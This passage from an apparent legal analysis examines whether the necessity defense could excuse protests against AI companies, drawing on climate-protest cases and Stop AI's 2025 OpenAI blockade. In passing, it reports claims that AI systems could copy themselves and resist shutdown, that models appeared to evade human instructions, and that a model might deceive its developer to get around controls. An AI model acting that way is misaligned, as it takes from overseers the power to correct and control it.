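The probability of a disaster can also grow large over many years without the disaster ever being close. At a constant risk of 3% a year, the top of the range that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Stuart Russell, the chance that disaster has struck within n years is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. It passes 50% after 23 years, even though the chance of escaping disaster in each of those years was 97%. Such a forecast, however many years it covers, would not show a judge that the harm is about to strike. If the judge required certainty instead, the forecast would have to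 cover about a century to reach even 95%.

The last-chance reading suits AI better than it suits climate change. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not recall a system that had escaped their control, since it could copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. If so, the last chance comes before someone builds or releases the system, perhaps long before anybody dies. The relevant date is then when such a system will exist, and many forecasts put that date close.

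In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that a weaker "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). OpenAI set a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 in *Research acceleration* (2026).

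METR's measurements are better evidence than executives' expectations because they describe what models have already done. METR tracks the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the figure would grow about tenfold in a year, to some 270 hours, and pass 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, in two years. A protester could argue that a danger growing this fast leaves little time between its first clear sign and the point where nobody can stop it.

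A prosecutor would have good answers, starting with the fact that none of these figures is a forecast of catastrophe. A model that can do a year's programming might still be easy to switch off, and METR has not identified a task length at which people lose control of a model. The trend may also slow before models reach such a length. And if the point of no return is two years away, Congress still has that time to act.

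The protester's best case would therefore involve a particular event, such as a training run due to start on a known date, with evidence that the resulting model would probably be impossible to contain. A probability of disaster spread over years might then support the last-chance reading, because she could at least say when the decision to be stopped would take effect. She would still have to explain why that run was the last chance when the company's previous run had not caused a catastrophe. Even then, she would have difficulty meeting California's "emergency" requirement, because it concerns the timing of the harm itself.

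### Warnings since 2015

For eleven years, people in the field have repeated warnings like the one in Sam Altman's 2015 blog post, and a skeptical juror could fairly wonder how a danger can be imminent for that long. Some warnings gave dates that have passed. In November 2014, Elon Musk wrote in an online comment that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was within five years, or ten at most. What counts as "seriously dangerous" is debatable, but no catastrophe had occurred by the end of 2024, and an expert who had made that prediction would face a difficult cross-examination.

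Most warnings gave no date, and the years without a disaster are only slight evidence against them. Someone who thought in 2015 that a catastrophe was most likely in the 2030s would have expected the world to be intact in 2026, as would someone who dismissed the idea entirely. A better check is whether the expected date keeps getting later, as it does with failed prophecies. For AI, it has tended to get earlier. In 2022, the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median in a larger survey by Grace and colleagues was 2047.

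The history therefore helps a defendant show that her fear was reasonable and long-standing. It is much weaker evidence that the danger was imminent on the day she blocked a door. It may even hurt her, because a prosecutor can point out that people who had known of the danger since 2015 had years to lobby, vote and sue.

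## Could the protest have prevented the harm?

A last chance to prevent a catastrophe excuses a crime only if the crime could help prevent it. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant must have "reasonably anticipated a direct causal relationship" between her conduct and averting the harm. Schwartz, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, calls that court's version of the defense typical of federal law.

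Judges look at what the protester could reasonably expect when she acted, whatever happened afterwards. A hiker who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard and finds the roof has fallen in can still use the necessity defense if the cabin looked sound from outside. Similarly, failing to stop a project doesn't by itself defeat a protester's defense, but she must have had good grounds to expect success.

### Stopping a harm, reducing it and publicizing it

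An unlawful act might stop a harm, reduce it slightly, or draw attention to it in the hope that somebody else will stop it. Courts readily count the first kind as prevention. In *Schoon*, the Ninth Circuit gave the example of someone who demolishes a house to create a firebreak and so saves a town. The court wrote that in such cases it is ordinarily "the volitional illegal act alone which, once taken, abates the evil."

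Courts have rarely accepted that drawing attention to a harm counts as preventing it. In *United States v. Esther Cassidy, John Schuchardt* (1979), a federal appeals court rejected a necessity defense from opponents of nuclear weapons who had thrown blood on the walls of the Pentagon. The court did not decide whether the weapons were illegal, because the defense would have failed either way. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit thought it unreasonable for a protester to assume that destroying draft records would affect the war in Vietnam.

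The pipeline defendants in Minnesota nearly conceded that their protest could not have directly prevented the harm. Judge Connolly, dissenting at the Minnesota Court of Appeals, noted that their brief claimed only an "anticipation of a direct causal connection," based on the chance that their act would make other people aware of climate change. He agreed that they had drawn attention to their cause, but thought attention alone would not change any law. MPR News reported that the trial judge had also required a direct connection but was still willing to hear their evidence.

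Courts differ most over acts that would reduce the harm only slightly. A 1991 Minnesota ruling against people who had trespassed to stop abortions relied partly on the lack of evidence that they had prevented any. Washington's "avoid or minimize" test is easier to meet. Ward's prosecutors argued that he had only temporarily inconvenienced the pipeline company's employees, but the Washington Court of Appeals wrote that what mattered most was "the intent of the protester, not the effectiveness of the protest." It still required the act to have "some ability" to reduce the harm. The state supreme court declined to review the decision in September 2019, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Ward*.

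### How much carbon dioxide did the closed valves hold back?

The Washington judges called one protest's effect on global warming as a whole "infinitesimal" without calculating it. The October 2016 closures allow a rough estimate. The pipelines could carry up to 2.8 million barrels a day, as much as 15% of American oil use, according to Reuters' *Climate Change Activists Disrupt Key Canada-U.S. Oil Pipelines* (2016). At least one restarted the same day. The activist website Stop Fossil Fuels, which Wilbert quotes in *How to Shut Off An Oil Pipeline*, estimated that the closures held back about 767,000 barrels. The website favors such protests, so it has no obvious reason to underestimate the number. All five pipelines running at full capacity would carry that much oil in about six and a half hours.

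Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the conversion that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses:

767,000 barrels × 0.43 tonnes ≈ 330,000 tonnes

The Global Carbon Project put the world's 2016 emissions from fossil fuels and industry at about 36 billion tonnes. The closures therefore held back about 0.0009% of that total, or just under five minutes of global emissions. If all five pipelines had been full and had stayed shut for a whole day, they would have held back about 18 minutes of emissions. These figures would be somewhat higher if they included the extra energy used to extract tar sands oil.

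Ward's own action may not have reduced emissions at all. *Activists raise stakes* (Park, 2016) puts the system he entered at 180,000 barrels a day, so closing it for a full day would have held back about a minute of world emissions. But the company told Reuters that it was not operating that part of the pipeline at the time. The appeals court wrote that Ward had stopped the flow of oil to refineries in two counties, but it had to read his evidence favorably, and the prosecution could have offered the company's account at a new trial.

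### What if other oil replaced it?

The estimate of 330,000 tonnes assumes nobody ever burned the oil or bought other oil instead. Both assumptions are doubtful. Oil held in a closed pipeline can still be delivered and burned after the valve reopens, and Stop Fossil Fuels itself thought the backed-up oil probably reached the market by rail. Enbridge, which operated two of the lines, said its deliveries would not change, and Reuters reported little effect on the oil market.

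If other oil replaces a share *r* of the stopped oil and pollutes just as much, the saving is 330,000 × (1 − *r*) tonnes. The table shows how the saving shrinks as *r* rises.

| What happens after the closure | Carbon dioxide saved | Equivalent in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody burns the oil or replaces it | 330,000 tonnes | 4 minutes 50 seconds |
| Refineries replace all of it with crude that pollutes 15% less | 50,000 tonnes | 43 seconds |
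| Refineries replace 90% of it with similar oil | 33,000 tonnes | 29 seconds |
| The same oil arrives later or by another route | None | None |

The second row gives some support to Ward's argument that tar sands oil is unusually harmful, since a closure could then do some good even if refineries bought ordinary crude instead. The court also relied on the danger that warming poses to Washington State, but considering only that harm does not increase the share a closure could prevent. Emissions from everywhere raise the sea on Washington's coast, so five minutes of global emissions account for an equally tiny share of the damage there.

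A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be serious. In 2023 the EPA estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, so 330,000 tonnes would do about $63 million. That is more than the oil was worth at $50 a barrel, and far more than the cut chains were worth. If the protesters had kept that oil from being burned and nobody had replaced it, they could have made a respectable argument that they chose the lesser evil. Replacement is the weak point in their case, because they prevented none of the damage if other oil replaced every barrel.

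### Why small contributions count in civil court

Governments have lost climate lawsuits after making a similar argument, that their share of emissions was too small to matter. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the federal government argued that regulating emissions from new cars would do little to protect Massachusetts's coastline, especially while emissions from China and India were growing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. American transport produced more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 6% of the world total, and the majority held that cutting it would slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, thought the connection between new-car rules and lost coastline was far too speculative.

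In *Urgenda* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order requiring the Dutch government to cut national emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, even though the country produced only about half a percent of the world's emissions. The court held that each country must do its part and that no reduction is negligible, because the world can emit only a limited amount before warming becomes dangerous.

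In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that kept officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as mines and power plants. They relied on the state constitution's right to a clean and healthful environment. The trial judge, Kathy Seeley, found in 2023 that every additional tonne of greenhouse gases made their injuries worse, and the Montana Supreme Court affirmed her decision in 2024. In 2020, the same court had upheld Leonard Higgins's conviction for closing a pipeline valve.

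Scale explains part of the difference. Emissions from the oil held back in 2016 would have equaled about 0.02 percent of the annual transport emissions at issue in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The pipeline companies also reopened their valves soon afterward, whereas a regulation applies year after year.

The legal questions differ too. To have standing, a plaintiff only has to show that a court order would partly reduce her injury, and she must still prove that the government broke the law. If the government had a duty to limit its own contribution to the harm, it can't escape that duty by pointing out that others contribute more. A trespasser who pleads necessity admits the act and has to show that the good she could expect to do justified it. If any reduction in harm were enough, anyone could lawfully block any road, farm or airport.

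Protesters can fairly object that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever prevents it. Courts have also been less demanding about replacement in civil cases. When Americans burn less oil, its price falls and people elsewhere may burn some of the oil saved, but the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* did not require the state to show how much.

### Two hours outside OpenAI

AI danger can't be measured in a unit like the tonne, so the simplest measure of a blockade is how long it delays the work. Stop AI members chained OpenAI's front door on a Saturday afternoon in February 2025, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The group's own notice had scheduled the protest for two hours.

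Suppose the blockade lasted that long. The remaining numbers are guesses. Say that one in five of the company's researchers wanted to enter the building that afternoon, and that they lost half their work because they could do the rest at home or use another door. Say also that half the company's progress in those hours came from people, and the other half from experiments already running on computers elsewhere. The lost progress is then:

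2 hours × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes

If the protesters had instead shut every researcher out for a full eight-hour working day, the same method would give two hours.

A delay at one company postpones a catastrophe by much less than the delay itself, because its rivals keep working. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At that ratio, a six-minute delay at OpenAI would postpone them by about 20 seconds. Even a long postponement would prevent harm only if somebody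 used the time to make the systems safer.

### When several companies compete

Replacement works differently for AI than for oil. Every barrel burned adds to warming, whoever sells it. But if the danger comes from the first AI system that nobody can control, it begins as soon as any company builds one. Suppose company A would do so on March 1 and company B on June 1. Stopping A for six weeks would delay the danger by six weeks, but stopping A forever would delay it by only three months, because B would still build its system in June. Stopping only B would not delay it at all.

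The danger might instead add up across companies, which would strengthen a protester's argument. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Permanently closing one of them would meaningfully reduce that risk, to about 3.9%, as long as its staff and customers did not move to the other four. Chaining a company's door shut for an afternoon would not achieve this reduction, because the company would stay in business.

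Statements from the industry would help a prosecutor here. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called a pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. If he is right about the rivals, blocking a careful company could increase the danger by letting a careless one get ahead. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about pausing but also thinks a slowdown would probably have to include China, because he believes safety requires years of extra time and the American lead is much shorter than that.

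A rule for the whole industry would cause a longer delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) modeled a proposal that AI companies wait 60 days before using a new frontier model for their own research. They calculated that this would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. They considered that disappointing, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, but it is about fifty times the delay estimated for Anthropic's decision alone.

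### Protests that work by changing minds

This arithmetic leaves out how the protesters expected to succeed. Stop AI demanded that OpenAI close and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which chaining a door could not achieve by itself. A member told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Sam Altman had received a subpoena. The pipeline protesters also wanted new laws, including a ban on new fossil fuel extraction, according to Park. If publicity leads to a law, a short blockade could matter far more than the seconds it gains directly.

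The Ninth Circuit objected in *Schoon* that such a plan needs "another volitional actor not controlled by the protestor" to take a further step. Taken literally, that would defeat some ordinary claims. Someone who breaks into an office to telephone the fire department depends on firefighters deciding to come, and surely no judge would deny her the defense for that reason. The objection is more persuasive as a point about how predictable the other person's decision is, since firefighters have a duty to respond and nearly always do, while a legislature is free to refuse.

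A protester would find it hard to show that kind of predictability. Historians can show that protest movements have changed laws, but showing that a particular blockade did is much harder, let alone that someone could have expected it to. The subpoena is weak evidence because the protesters' own side obtained it for their criminal case. AI companies face more pressure to slow down than they did in early 2025, but Ortutay links the recent increase to AI models that appeared to evade human instructions.

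She might answer that a very small chance of a very large effect is enough. If a blockade had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an international halt, its expected benefit could exceed the harm of chaining a door. *Schoon* leaves little room for this argument, because it requires a judge to assess "the likelihood that an alleged harm will be abated." A further, practical objection is that if attention counts as prevention, a more disruptive crime has a stronger causal link because it attracts more attention.

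Washington is a partial exception, because the court in *Ward* thought jurors could consider evidence that civil disobedience works. A defendant in San Francisco would have to persuade a judge to follow that reasoning even though the California instruction refers to preventing a harm and does not mention minimizing it.

### Could one person's act ever be enough?

One person could probably meet the causal test if the danger came from a single identifiable system. An OpenAI employee who cut the power to agents carrying out an attack could expect to stop that attack, regardless of what other companies were doing. An outsider might also meet the test if she blocked the source of the harm itself, as in *Schoon*'s example of protesters who stop a delivery of poison to the water supply.

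It is hard to think of any crime that would qualify when the danger comes from a race among several companies. A short blockade achieves too little. An act destructive enough to set one company back by months would itself cause much more harm, which weakens the claim to have chosen the lesser evil. The company's rivals would also continue.

Lawful acts by one person are not much more effective. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and the AI Futures Project estimates that his decision to delay training gained two or three days. A single voter or legislator would normally gain less. But people who vote, lobby or resign in protest do not have to show that their actions will work, because they have committed no crime to excuse.

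## Were there lawful alternatives?

A protester on trial has to show that she had no lawful alternative to the crime, such as voting, lobbying or suing. Almost every protester could have done something legal, so the argument is usually about how good the alternative had to be. Some judges apply what this report calls the "open-channel standard" and find a lawful alternative whenever any legal channel is open, however poor its prospects. Others apply an "effectiveness standard" and count a channel only if it had a reasonable chance of preventing the harm in time. Federal judges ask about a "reasonable" alternative and California judges about an "adequate" one, but neither word settles which standard applies.

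The choice of standard rarely matters in ordinary cases. In 2017 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Utah, rejected the defense of a man named Black, who had kept a gun illegally. He had no telephone, but several neighbors lived within 30 feet and his adult cousin was in the house. Asking one of them for help would have been a lawful alternative under either standard. Protest cases are harder because lawful channels are often open but have produced nothing for years.

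### The minister on the railroad tracks

Washington's courts applied both standards in the case of the Reverend George Taylor. On September 29, 2016, Taylor stood on railroad tracks in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil through the city. He chose a time when no train was due and notified the railroad company, but his protest held up the yard for 45 minutes. He had already written to both his U.S. senators, delivered petitions, urged the city council to reduce the danger of spills, and worked on a ballot initiative to regulate the trains.

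The trial judge heard three experts and allowed the necessity defense. A superior court judge reversed that ruling, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the reversal in 2020. "There are always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws," the majority wrote, in a passage that the Climate Litigation Database quotes. The majority did not ask whether Taylor's petitions could have worked. It also objected that *Ward*, the ruling in favor of the pipeline protester, might let people break valid laws whenever "protests and petitions are unsuccessful."

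The Washington Supreme Court reversed in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). Justice Owens pointed out that a hiker who breaks into a cabin during a snowstorm also violates a constitutional law, yet nobody would refuse her the defense on the ground that she could have lobbied earlier for a snowstorm exemption. Owens wrote that a defendant can take the question of lawful alternatives to a jury with evidence that he tried the alternative, had no time to try it, or had a history of futile attempts. Taylor's years of letters and petitions were enough to meet this test.

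That test came from a case about a man who illegally had a gun after a shooting and had never called the police. Jurors can judge fairly easily whether calling the police would have worked, but whether another year of lobbying would have worked is much more a matter of opinion. Their answers may depend on whether they share the defendant's politics.

Owens also held lawful alternatives to a higher standard than unlawful acts. A lawful alternative counted only if it "would be effective in avoiding the purported harm," but Taylor had to show only that he blocked the tracks to try to reduce the harm. Neither a letter to a senator nor a 45-minute blockade would stop climate change. It would be fairer to compare the crime's chance of helping with that of the lawful options still open, though many protesters would fail that test.

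### The Delta 5's own testimony

Five protesters in Everett, Washington, had lost on the same element before the *Haskell* ruling. In September 2014 they set up a metal tripod over a rail yard crossing and chained themselves to it, with Abigail Brockway sitting twenty feet up. Supporters called them the Delta 5, after the yard. At their trial in January 2016, Judge Anthony Howard let a retired chemistry professor, a physician and a policy researcher testify for the necessity defense, according to HeraldNet's *Court affirms trespassing convictions of Everett's Delta 5*.

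After the testimony ended, Howard found that the five had established every element of the necessity defense except the lack of a lawful alternative. He refused to instruct the jury on the defense because no reasonable juror could find in their favor on that element. The jury acquitted them of obstructing a train and convicted them of trespass.

The defendants' own evidence had made this ruling easy. Mann (2018) recounts in *State of Washington v. Abigail C. Brockway* that Patrick Mazza admitted legal protests were also effective. Michael LaPointe was running for office and believed he could combat climate change if he won. Brockway wanted the governor to reject new fossil fuel projects, and she planned to keep attending hearings and writing letters. Two of the experts conceded that they had no data showing illegal protests worked better than legal ones, although the physician cited a study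 that found they did. Their own lawyer told the judge that one could go on "ad infinitum" about reasonable alternatives.

Four of the five appealed, arguing that a reasonable alternative had to be an effective one. Mann replied that they would lose even under that test, because they all believed the solution was political and intended to keep pursuing a political solution. A year later the same division of the court ruled for Ward, who was also still taking lawful steps but had testified that these were not enough on their own. The difference between the two cases is slight. After *Haskell*, a Washington judge would probably have let a jury hear the Delta 5's defense, because Mazza had worked on climate policy since 1998 and Jackie Minchew had met members of Congress and lost an election.

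An AI protester would face the same cross-examination. The ban Stop AI demands would require legislation, so a prosecutor would ask its members why they had not pursued it by lawful political means.

### When somebody else has already sued

Tim DeChristopher, a University of Utah student, would probably have lost under either standard. In December 2008 he posed as a bidder at a federal auction of oil and gas leases and won 14 parcels for almost $1.8 million, which he could not pay. Two days earlier, environmental groups had sued to stop the government from issuing leases on 77 of the 131 parcels, and in January a judge blocked those leases. In *United States of America v. Tim DeChristopher*, Judge Baldock (2012) upheld the exclusion of the necessity defense, reasoning that DeChristopher could have filed or joined such a lawsuit, a "legal (and more effective)" way to prevent the leases. DeChristopher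 was sentenced to two years in prison.

Baldock relied partly on hindsight. On the day of the auction, nobody knew that the lawsuit would succeed, and formal challenges to all 131 parcels had failed to stop the sale. But DeChristopher had not tried to join the lawsuit, and a judge still had time to act, because the government would issue leases only after the winning bidders had paid.

A German case raised the harder question of what a protester may do if the harm begins while a lawsuit is pending. The city of Flensburg had given a developer a permit to clear a wood near the railway station for a hotel. Opponents held vigils, negotiated with the owner and challenged the permit in court. On February 19, 2021, before the court ruled, workers fenced off the site and began felling trees. One activist stayed in the trees until the evening of February 22, and prosecutors charged him with trespass.

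In *Urteil vom 07.11.2022* (2022), AG Flensburg, a local court, acquitted a defendant who had taken part in an occupation to stop trees being felled. The judge held that a lawful alternative counted only if it was as suitable as the occupation for averting the danger, and she gave the defendant some latitude in judging whether it was. It helped him that he and others had tried lawful routes first, and that the felling was irreversible, since saplings planted as compensation would take many years to absorb as much carbon dioxide. She also thought he could reasonably doubt that official climate measures were enough, since Germany's Constitutional Court had found the national climate law partly unconstitutional in 2021.

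The Higher Regional Court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal in August 2023. It agreed that climate change was a lasting danger. But according to *Baumbesetzung* (Richartz and Willems, 2024), it held that nobody may use the necessity defense to bypass an orderly court procedure that the law provides for settling a conflict. This rule applied whether or not the lawsuit would have saved the trees, which the judges could not tell from the lower court's findings. A summary by the Climate Litigation Database gives another reason for the reversal, that one tree has only a tiny effect on the global climate. *Baumbesetzung* describes the reasoning in more detail and reports that the court did not decide that point, so its account is probably more reliable.

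One objection to the appeal court's rule is that an orderly procedure can be useless. The trees were felled before the administrative court ruled, and the newspaper taz reported in July 2022 that construction had begun while litigation continued. Supporters of the rule worry more about the precedent. *Klimanotstand über Gewaltenteilung?*, a 2022 article on the German legal website Verfassungsblog, argued that the acquittal gave people an incentive to break the law in future.

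The table shows the outcome of each of the four cases under each standard. An outcome is a prediction if no court applied that standard to those facts.

| Case | Lawful route | Open-channel standard | Effectiveness standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Petitions, city council, ballot initiative | Defense excluded in 2020 | Jury may hear it, 2021 |
| Delta 5 | Elections, hearings, letters | Defense fails | Jury would probably hear it |
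| DeChristopher | Joining a pending lawsuit | Defense fails | Defense probably fails, because the lawsuit worked |
| Flensburg | Lawsuit against the permit | Acquittal reversed in 2023 | Acquitted in 2022 |

### What an AI protester could do instead

A judge who uses the open-channel standard could quickly reject an AI protester's defense. As of late 2026, the protester can write to legislators, campaign for candidates, complain to California's attorney general, demonstrate on the public sidewalk outside OpenAI, and sue or support people who have already sued. If she works for an AI company, she can also report dangers as a whistleblower.

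Under the effectiveness standard, the judge would have to ask what these channels can achieve and how quickly. Courts can act against an AI company within days if the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. About a week later, Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But ordering a company to stop developing frontier AI would be a much bigger step for a judge than this order, which concerned a danger to one identifiable person and an account OpenAI had already suspended.

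Legislatures are slower, but two recent state laws deal with catastrophic risks from AI. A protester who calls lobbying futile would have to explain those laws.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of the following:

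- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Most catastrophe claims about frontier AI would fit this definition, since a system that escaped control and killed everyone would exceed the threshold of 50 people.

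Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can report incidents to the same office. The law protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

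These requirements are modest compared with what the protesters want. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million line. The law does not let any official stop a training run or a release. Its reporting rules also have gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's duty to report the attack would apparently depend on another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

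New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislative leaders later agreed to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law, and Governor Kathy Hochul then signed it that December.

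### Has the legislature already chosen?

These laws give a prosecutor a version of the argument that defeated the medical necessity defense in *Oakland Cannabis*. California's legislators considered the danger that an AI system might escape control and chose disclosure over prohibition. The prosecutor could argue that a trespasser who pleads necessity is asking the jury to overrule that choice. The Schleswig court reasoned similarly about climate change. It held that nobody may invoke necessity to justify stopping lawful activities that emit carbon dioxide, because German law does not yet require climate neutrality.

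The defense has a good answer, because California's legislature has not decided that frontier AI is safe enough or that stopping it would do more harm than continuing, whereas Congress had settled the point in dispute in *Oakland Cannabis*. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The legislature accepted disclosure requirements after failing to get this partial ban, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it thought a ban unnecessary. Regulating a danger also doesn't normally rule out emergency action. Fire codes require exits and sprinklers, but nobody would read them as forbidding a passer-by to break a window during a fire.

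SB 53 may help a defendant answer the objection that her fears are speculative, because it shows that legislators took catastrophic risk seriously enough to pass a law about it. The statute probably doesn't exclude the necessity defense by itself, at least under the Model Penal Code.

The law makes her claim that she had no lawful alternative harder to defend. A prosecutor can point to an office that accepts reports from the public, an attorney general with power to sue, and legislators who have recently acted on the danger she describes. But the Stop AI members who chained OpenAI's door in February 2025 could not have used SB 53's reporting office, because Newsom did not sign the law until that September. They could still have campaigned for such a law.

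### How well do the lawful routes have to work?

The defense is about preventing harm, so a lawful alternative can be worthwhile without achieving a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. No lawful route has achieved such a ban so far, and a protester who wanted one could describe years of campaigning as futile. But a safety law that slightly reduces the chance of catastrophe does some good, while the blockade in the earlier estimate delayed OpenAI's work by about six minutes. A judge who compared lobbying with the blockade would very likely find lobbying the better choice, even though both had left most of the danger in place.

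A protester would therefore need evidence about timing. If she could show that a dangerous training run was due to start next week, waiting for an election would be little use. The employee who cuts power to a server room during an attack has the best case, although she would still have to explain why she could not phone someone with authority to shut the system down. In *Haskell*, Owens cited an earlier Washington case in which calling the police was an adequate alternative by itself.

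It is also unclear whose failed attempts at lawful action count. Taylor relied mostly on his own letters and petitions, whereas the Flensburg judge counted negotiations by the defendant's group. An AI protester would want the broader rule, since few people have campaigned on AI for forty years, as Ward had on the environment. The broader rule seems fair, because courts let other people's lawsuits count against a defendant, as they did in DeChristopher's case.

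### What the 2026 lawsuits do to the defense

While the November 2026 lawsuit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits is pending, it helps prosecutors of anyone who blockades an AI company after the filing. Prosecutors can cite DeChristopher's case and ask why the defendant did not support the lawsuit or file her own. If the plaintiffs won an injunction, her defense would be even weaker, because the lawful route would have worked.

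A dismissal for lack of standing would give a protester some evidence that she had no lawful alternative, because courts would have told her to sue and then ruled that people with the same complaint could not. Under *Haskell*'s test, she could offer the dismissal as part of a history of futile attempts. It would help most if she protested after the dismissal, since lawful alternatives are judged by what was available at the time. If she protested earlier, it would at most confirm that she had been right to expect little from the courts, though Baldock used a later court order against DeChristopher in much the same way.

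The prosecutor could reply that a dismissal for lack of standing decides only who may sue. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without any such loss. The protester probably couldn't meet the private plaintiff's requirement either, so she would have to petition an official, which still counts as a lawful alternative under the open-channel standard. The Ninth Circuit treats Congress as always available, and it told the young plaintiffs in *Juliana* to take their case to the political branches. A protester in a federal court within that circuit therefore always has a lawful alternative, even if every judge refuses to hear her claim.

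A court might instead hear the evidence and rule that the companies had done nothing unlawful, or that the danger was unproven. *Haskell*'s phrase "futile attempts" does not clearly distinguish claims that judges refused to hear from claims they heard and rejected. Judges should draw that distinction, because otherwise a protester who sued and lost on the merits would have a better excuse for a crime than one who never sued.

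## What happened when an AI protester went to trial?

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI who had planned to argue that the danger of AI made her protest necessary. It is not clear from published accounts whether the judge let the jury consider this necessity defense, which weakens the conviction as evidence about such defenses.

### A chained door on a Saturday

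Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She had protested for decades against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, according to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet.

On February 22, 2025, she and other Stop AI members went to OpenAI's offices on Third Street. KQED reported that Guido Reichstadter told the crowd they had "the right of necessity" to act against "an imminent threat to our lives," then chained and locked the front door. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group, said through a bullhorn that they would try to stop the company from building artificial general intelligence. He called the protest an "act of civil disobedience."

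According to the San Francisco District Attorney's account of the trial evidence, the protesters sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called 911. Police officers told them they were on private property but could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. Kaufmyn and others refused to move, and the officers cited them.

These facts made a necessity defense harder to argue. OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, so there was little work to stop. The blockade may not have delayed the company's progress by even the six minutes estimated earlier, since that estimate assumed some researchers wanted to come in. If the protesters wanted attention, they could have attracted a good deal of it legally from the sidewalk.

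Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors under the California Penal Code:

- interfering with a business (section 602.1(a))
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse at a riot (section 409)

Despite its name, the last offense did not require prosecutors to prove that there was a riot, because section 409 also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning.

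### The subpoena to Sam Altman

Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner, who were originally due to stand trial together, admitted blocking OpenAI's doors. They said they were going to court to raise awareness of their cause, not to prove their innocence. Stop AI predicted that, for the first time in history, "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction from AI.

In November 2025, a member of the defense team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. This was good publicity, but it also had a legal purpose, because testimony from Altman himself would avoid the hearsay problem with his past warnings about AI.

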